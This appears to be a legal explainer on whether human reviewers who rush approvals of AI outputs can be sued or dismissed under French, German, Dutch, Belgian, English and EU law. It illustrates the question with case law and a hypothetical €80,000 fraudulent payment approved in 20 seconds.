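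Under this rule, a reviewer who approves outputs too quickly would normally be protected from claims by third parties, because careless work is still part of the job. *Retour sur l'immunité personnelle restreinte du préposé* (Laydu, 2008) traces the exceptions through later judgments. The employee loses the protection if the harm results from a criminal offence or an intentional fault, or if the employee acted entirely outside the job. A loan officer who used the approval screen to refuse an ex-partner out of spite would be personally liable.

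In the Cousin judgment, the Cour de cassation held that an employee convicted of an intentional offence must compensate the victim even if the employer ordered the offence. Laydu reads a 2008 judgment as extending this liability to unintentional offences, which would matter most for reviewers whose mistakes can injure people.

German law lets outsiders sue the employee directly. The limits on employees' liability apply only between employee and employer, so an injured person can claim full damages from the employee even for ordinary carelessness. The employee can then ask the employer to cover the share it must bear under those limits, but this is little help if the employer is insolvent. Office workers are protected mainly because section 823 of the Civil Code covers injury to interests such as health and property, so someone who has only lost money generally needs another legal basis.

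Dutch and English law also allow claims against the employee. An injured person rarely has a reason to make one, because the employer is liable for the same wrong and is more likely to have money or insurance.

Until 1 January 2025, an employer's customers and other contracting partners could rarely sue its employees under Belgian law. According to Osborne Clarke, Book 6 of the new Civil Code abolished this near-immunity and kept the employer liable for its employees' faults. L&E Global's *What Does Book 6 of the New Civil Code Mean* explains that a customer can now sue the company under the contract and, separately, the person who carried out the work.

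Lexgo warns that even an employee can now face such a claim, and Andersen's *Are employees now liable for damages they cause while working?* (2025) covers the effect on claims by customers and suppliers. But the reform kept Article 18 of the Belgian Employment Contracts Act, which makes employees liable to outsiders and their employer only for fraud, gross fault, or habitual slight fault. A Belgian reviewer who misreads one file therefore remains protected.

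### Claims by the employer

France again protects employees most. An employer can recover money from an employee only for *faute lourde*, which requires an intention to harm the employer and not just a harmful act (Cour de cassation, 2017). The court set aside awards of €40,000 and €15,000 to two companies because the lower court had not established that intention. CMS's *La faute lourde* describes a judgment of April 2022 that took the same approach, in which a company successfully relied on *faute lourde* against a former sales manager after he had resigned, in a dispute about unfair competition.

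Under Article 7:661 of the Dutch Civil Code, employees must compensate their employer for damage only if they acted with intent or conscious recklessness, although the circumstances can occasionally justify a different result. Conscious recklessness is hard to prove because the employee must have been aware, immediately before acting, that the conduct was reckless. Article 6:170 applies the same condition when an employer has compensated an outsider and wants to recover the money from the employee. Luxembourg sets a somewhat lower bar for liability. Under its Labour Code, quoted by the Luxembourg Cour de cassation (2024), employers bear the risks of their business, but employees are liable for damage they cause deliberately or through gross negligence.

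In Germany, the employee's share depends mainly on the degree of fault:

| Degree of fault | What the employee normally pays |
|---|---|
| Slightest negligence | Nothing |
| Normal negligence | A share of the loss |
| Gross negligence | Usually all of it, but a court may reduce the amount |
| Intent | All of it |

The judges developed this scale themselves, and they adjust the result to the circumstances. They consider the employee's pay and position, the size of the loss, how error-prone the work is, and whether the employer could have planned for the loss or insured it. According to Arbeitskammer's *Haftungsrechtliche Fragen*, guidance from a German chamber of labour, employees generally pay at most half for normal negligence. One of its examples is an employee who checks incoming invoices so late that the company loses claims. The employer has to prove the employee was at fault, as a model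 answer from Universität Potsdam explains.

For example, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's 2007 judgment *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Bank gegen einen Wertpapierhändler wegen Nichtbeachtung einer “Stop-Loss-Order” eines Kunden* concerned a bank's claim against one of its securities advisers. A customer had told the adviser to buy 500 shares and to set an automatic sale if the price fell to €20.20. The adviser entered the purchase but not the automatic sale. The price fell to €19 the next evening and opened at €13 the morning after. The bank compensated the customer and claimed €17,843.68 from the adviser.

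He said he had forgotten the order. The courts did not believe him, partly because a day earlier he had ignored another customer's order to sell the same shares, and he had admitted hoping the price would recover. They found he had broken the instruction deliberately and had been grossly negligent about the loss. He had to pay the full amount, about three and a half months' salary.

The judges examined those two points separately because German law requires the employee's fault to relate to both the breach of duty and the loss. Someone can deliberately skip a check without expecting harm. The adviser had trusted that things would turn out all right, and an impatient reviewer might do the same.

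The adviser also blamed the bank for high staff turnover. The Bundesarbeitsgericht accepts that an employer's poor organisation of work can reduce what the employee owes, but only if it contributed to the loss. The adviser had fewer than 70 customers, worked normal hours, and did not claim to have taken over the work of colleagues who had left. The court also rejected his complaint about a lack of supervision, because it would hardly have been practical for a third person to check every customer order at short intervals. Complaining about understaffing is therefore unlikely to help a reviewer who cannot show how it affected their own work.

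The common-law rule is the harshest on paper. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the son's ordinary negligence was enough to break an implied promise in his employment contract to take reasonable care, and that he had to repay the money.

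Employers and insurers have made little use of this rule. British insurers agreed informally not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), a cleaning company had to indemnify Ford, but the Court of Appeal refused to let it take over Ford's claim against a careless employee. English judgments do not bind courts in Ireland, the largest common-law country in the EU, but they can be persuasive there.

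### Dismissal for approving too quickly

The closest European case to a rushed AI approval concerned a German bank transfer in 2012 that did not involve AI. A clerk was transferring €62.40 when he fell asleep with his finger on the "2" key and entered €222,222,222.22. A supervisor approved the transfer. According to The Hindu, another colleague later noticed the mistake and corrected it.

The bank dismissed the supervisor, who had worked there since 1986, but not the clerk. DAHAG (2019), a German legal service, reports that the bank accused her of deliberately deceiving it about her work, arguing that she would have caught the error if she had checked the documents. She had checked 812 documents that day, most of them in just over a second each. The labour court in Hesse ruled in her favour and noted her enormous workload. *Cashier asleep with finger on keyboard launched a €222,222,222 transaction*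 (Paterson, 2013) also reports that the court found the dismissal unfair.

The court thought the employee deserved a reprimand, and it did not have to decide who would have paid if the money had been lost. Still, the ruling makes it harder for a German employer to dismiss a reviewer for a first mistake made on a day when it gave them hundreds of items. A reviewer who keeps working the same way after a reprimand has less protection against dismissal, particularly if the employer has reduced the workload.

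### An €80,000 payment approved in 20 seconds

Suppose the company with the AI payment agent owes a regular supplier €80,000. A fraudster sends a forged email with new bank details, the agent accepts them, and a reviewer approves the payment after 20 seconds. The money is gone, and the company still owes the supplier. The reviewer earns €3,500 a month before tax. She had nothing to do with the fraud, so the remaining question is whether the company can recover any of the money from her or dismiss her.

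*The quota left no time for a fuller check.* The company requires two reviewers to check all 2,000 daily payments between them. Each has 315 minutes for 1,000 payments, or about 19 seconds per payment. The reviewer spent slightly longer than that on this one, which was enough to compare the supplier's name and the amount with the invoice but not to phone the supplier.

Her best defence is that the company organised the work so that nobody could do it properly. The company could answer that she should have spent more time on the largest payments. If she had taken four minutes for each of the 20 largest, she would still have had about 14 seconds for each of the others. That answer is reasonable if the software let her sort payments by amount and nobody penalised her for falling behind, but not if the software showed her payments one at a time and timed her.

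A German court would probably find slight or normal negligence and then reduce the employee's share of the damages because the company was also at fault. She would most likely owe nothing or a small amount. One example the Arbeitskammer gives of the slightest negligence is a mistake made in an emergency, under great pressure and with no time to think. A daily quota is not an emergency, so the comparison is imperfect, but the company could have foreseen and prevented the pressure. A reprimand might be lawful, though even that seems unfair if she was working as instructed.

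*She had enough time.* Now suppose that the company sent her only 60 payments that day. At four minutes each, reviewing them properly would have taken four hours, and she had more than five. The screen warned her that the supplier's account number had changed, and she had been trained to respond to that warning by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. She approved the payment after 20 seconds without phoning.

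A German court could find gross negligence. The Bundesarbeitsgericht reserves that term for an unusually serious lack of care, in which someone ignores what would have been obvious to anyone in the situation. It also considers what the particular employee could recognise. A clear warning and recent training would make it hard for her to claim she did not see the danger. If she had phoned about dozens of changed accounts before and forgot only this once, normal negligence would be more likely.

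Even for gross negligence, she would probably not have to pay the full €80,000, which is almost 23 months' salary. In the bank adviser's case, the court saw no clear disproportion between the loss and his pay, but the loss was only three and a half months' salary. The court mentioned a limit of three months' salary that lawyers had often proposed, which would be €10,500 for her, but did not adopt it as a rule. For normal negligence, half of the loss would be €40,000, more than 11 months' salary, so a court would have good reason to set a lower share.

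The other countries' rules would give these results:

| Country | What she owes the company if the quota left no time | What she owes if she had four minutes and ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably nothing or a small share | Probably a share, limited in view of her salary |
| France | Nothing | Nothing, because she did not intend to harm the company |
| Netherlands | Nothing | Nothing, unless she knew at the time that approving was reckless |
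| Belgium | Probably nothing | Possibly compensation, if the court finds gross fault or habitual carelessness |
| England | Possibly compensation in theory, but less if the company was also at fault | Possibly the full loss in theory, but a claim is unlikely |

A habit of approving payments quickly can help an employee avoid liability in the Netherlands but count against her in Belgium. If she had approved payments in 20 seconds each for months without incident, a Dutch court might conclude that she no longer noticed the risk and so was not consciously reckless. In Belgium, her employer could use those months to show that her carelessness was habitual, though this would be hard if her manager had seen the approval times and said nothing.

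English courts also consider the employer's conduct. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a patient died after an inexperienced hospital doctor gave an anaesthetic wrongly. The Court of Appeal refused to make the doctor reimburse the hospital board in full, because the board had left such work to someone without enough experience or supervision. A company that puts an untrained employee in charge of approving payments would face the same objection.

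Whichever country's law applies, the outcome will depend on evidence about the work as well as the payment:

| Evidence | Suggests fault by the reviewer | Suggests fault by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | She had 60 payments and time to spare | She had 1,000 payments and a deadline |
| Training | She had recently practised with a forged change of bank details | Nobody had explained how to check a new account number |
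| Warnings | Warnings were rare and usually justified | The same warning appeared on most payments, nearly always for no reason |
| Logs | She took seconds while colleagues with the same workload took minutes | Managers had seen short review times for a year without acting |

The company must also show that a proper review would have prevented the loss. Test results can help show this. If her colleagues catch 70% of planted errors of this kind when they have four minutes, she probably would have caught this one in the same time. If they catch only 15%, the payment would probably have gone out even after a proper review. The same test applies to the company's own fault, so a quota reduces her share only if it contributed to the loss.

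### Why a refused applicant would sue the lender

Suppose that one of the lender's reviewers confirms a wrong refusal after 40 seconds. The applicant has several reasons to pursue the lender and not the reviewer:

- Article 82 of the GDPR provides for compensation from controllers and processors, and an employee who follows the lender's instructions is neither.
- An applicant who has only lost money has a weak claim against an employee in several countries. In France, the Costedoat rule would normally defeat it.
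- The lender has more money, holds the records and can correct the decision.

The applicant may not be able to find out who the reviewer was. In Pankki S (C-579/21), a 2023 case involving a Finnish bank, a man wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the right of access does not generally extend to the names of employees who acted on the bank's instructions. An applicant can get the names only if they are essential for exercising the applicant's rights, and the employees' own rights must also be taken into account.

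A lender also cannot avoid liability just because its reviewers ignored a policy requiring them to read every file. In a case about the German legal publisher juris (C-741/21), the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a controller does not avoid paying compensation merely by showing that someone acting under its authority failed to follow instructions.

The lender could compensate the applicant and then try to recover the money from the reviewer, but this would be risky. The reviewer would probably argue that nobody could properly read 150 files a day. If a court accepted that defence, hundreds of other refused applicants could use the judgment in their own claims as evidence that the lender's decisions were solely automated.

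### Whether personal liability makes reviewers more careful

The case for personal liability is that people take more care when they have something to lose. A reviewer with enough time, training and authority is the last person who can stop a wrong payment, so it would be odd if they could ignore a clear warning without consequences. In the experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, people who had to account for their accuracy relied less on automation, which supports part of this argument. But the experiment did not test financial liability, and an employer can hold reviewers accountable without making them pay.

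The strongest criticism comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having little control over the system, while the system and its makers keep their reputations. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators received much of the blame, although a control-room light had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed.

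Much as Elish describes, the German bank dismissed the supervisor who had to check 812 documents and kept the clerk who had made the mistake. The person who approves is easy to blame because the record contains their name and the time of approval, while the manager who set the workload often does not appear in it.

But an operator can be both overburdened and at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her distraction, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. It was wrong to look only at the driver, for the reasons Elish gives, but those reasons do not mean that she had no responsibility.

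Business leaders disagree about whom to blame when an AI system makes a consequential error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by the Wharton School, a US business school. About a quarter would hold the employee who used the system responsible, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure.

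The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how a court would decide. It does suggest that how a reviewer is treated after an error could depend on which manager handles it. Organisations should therefore write down beforehand who is responsible for the choice of system, the workload and the individual review.

A single mistake can also cause more damage than an employee could pay for. Entrepreneur describes a US retailer where an employee's faulty instruction led an AI system to email over 18,000 customers within six hours about nonexistent refunds and cancellations. The account comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, who has an interest in such stories. But someone who approved that instruction could plausibly do more harm in an afternoon than a careless clerk could in a year. Making them liable for all of it would not make them proportionately more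 careful, because they could not pay.

Liability can also push reviewers towards the wrong decisions. Wrong refusals come to light far less often than missed repayments, so a reviewer who could be held liable for mistakes would have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants. People harmed by those refusals could not easily prove it. Other reviewers might follow the system because a mistake is easier to defend when the software also made it.

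In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone, though it did not want reviewers to be free of all consequences. It warned that an organisation can end up blaming reviewers for harm caused by its own choice or design of the system. Reviewers may report that an algorithm flags some group too often, but the organisation must not make them responsible for overseeing the whole process.

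A reviewer who ignores a clear warning despite having time to act on it should be held accountable, but a reprimand is usually enough, or dismissal after repeated failures. Recovering the loss from the reviewer makes sense mainly when the reviewer acted dishonestly. French and Dutch law come close to this result, German law reaches it less predictably, and in England it depends largely on employers choosing not to pursue their employees for the loss.

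### What the EU's liability directives change

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not make reviewers liable. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer, and in some cases from importers and others in the supply chain, if a defective product causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

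The directive could indirectly help employees whose work affects people's safety. If a defective AI system recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse approves it, the nurse's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. But the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from someone else later, depending on national law. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help with a refused loan or a misdirected payment of €80,000.

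The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The withdrawal leaves these questions to national law.

It probably makes little difference to reviewers. The proposal's recitals excluded harm that results from a human assessment when the AI system only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that an injured person can then trace the harm to what a human did. This holds only if the human actually made an assessment, which is in doubt when a reviewer has 20 seconds.

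### Protecting reviewers

The clearest legal protection covers only people who work for digital labour platforms. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems the competence, training and authority to override decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing that job, so an employee should not be punished for reactivating a courier's account against the software's recommendation.

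A directive normally does not bind a private company until a state has written it into national law, so reviewers in a country that missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 may have to rely on general employment law. The protection also applies only to exercising the oversight role, so it would not clearly cover someone who approves everything without reading it.

The AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers authority and support (Article 26), but it does not prohibit dismissing them for using that authority. Under Article 87, EU whistleblower protection applies to people who report breaches of the Act, and it already covers reports of data protection breaches. The lender's reviewers could rely on this protection if they reported that nobody was reading the files, but not if they simply disagreed with the system about one applicant.

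*Written objections.* A reviewer who cannot do the work properly in the time allowed should tell the employer so in writing. German employees call this an overload notice. In the payments example, the reviewer could write that she received 1,000 payments on 14 May, can properly examine about 78 a day, and therefore could not phone suppliers about changed bank details. She should also ask which payments to check first.

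Such a notice shows that the employer knew about the problem, and it supplies the details that the German bank adviser could not give. It does not excuse a reviewer for being careless with the payments they do examine. An employer should answer the notice, because an unanswered notice is strong evidence against the employer in a later dispute.

The EDPS recommends that the reviewer's job description explicitly state the power to override the system. Its checklist also includes a maximum workload per shift and a formal procedure for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but private employers can adopt the same measures. With a written limit of 78 payments, for example, both the employer and the reviewer would know when the company had assigned too much work.

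An employer's insurance does not necessarily protect the employee. The German bank had two policies. One excluded knowing breaches of duty, and the other would have let the insurer recover its payment from the adviser, so the Bundesarbeitsgericht counted neither policy in his favor. An employer that wants to protect its reviewers should get the insurer to waive recourse against them, except in cases of intent. Reviewers should ask to see that clause, because an employer that says "we are insured" may have insurance that covers only the company.

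*Indemnities.* An employer can also promise to pay claims that outsiders bring against a reviewer, and not to recover losses from the reviewer unless they acted intentionally. Some employees already have part of this protection through collective agreements. According to Haufe, one such agreement, for the German public sector, limits municipal employees' liability to cases of intent or gross negligence.

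In Belgium, an employee's liability can also depend on the employer's contract with the customer. Baker McKenzie notes that the parties can largely contract out of the new rule on claims outside the contract. According to Mondaq, the contract could exclude liability for an employee's gross negligence, and the employee could rely on this clause if the customer sued. Such a clause cannot cover fraud or intentional misconduct.

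Freelance reviewers need these promises most. The national limits on what an employer can recover generally protect employees, so a contractor who approves a wrong payment may owe the full loss unless the contract provides otherwise. In an opinion piece, McClune writes that some companies dismissed experienced staff and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. These contractors may earn more than they did as employees, but a single €80,000 mistake could cost them far more than the extra pay.
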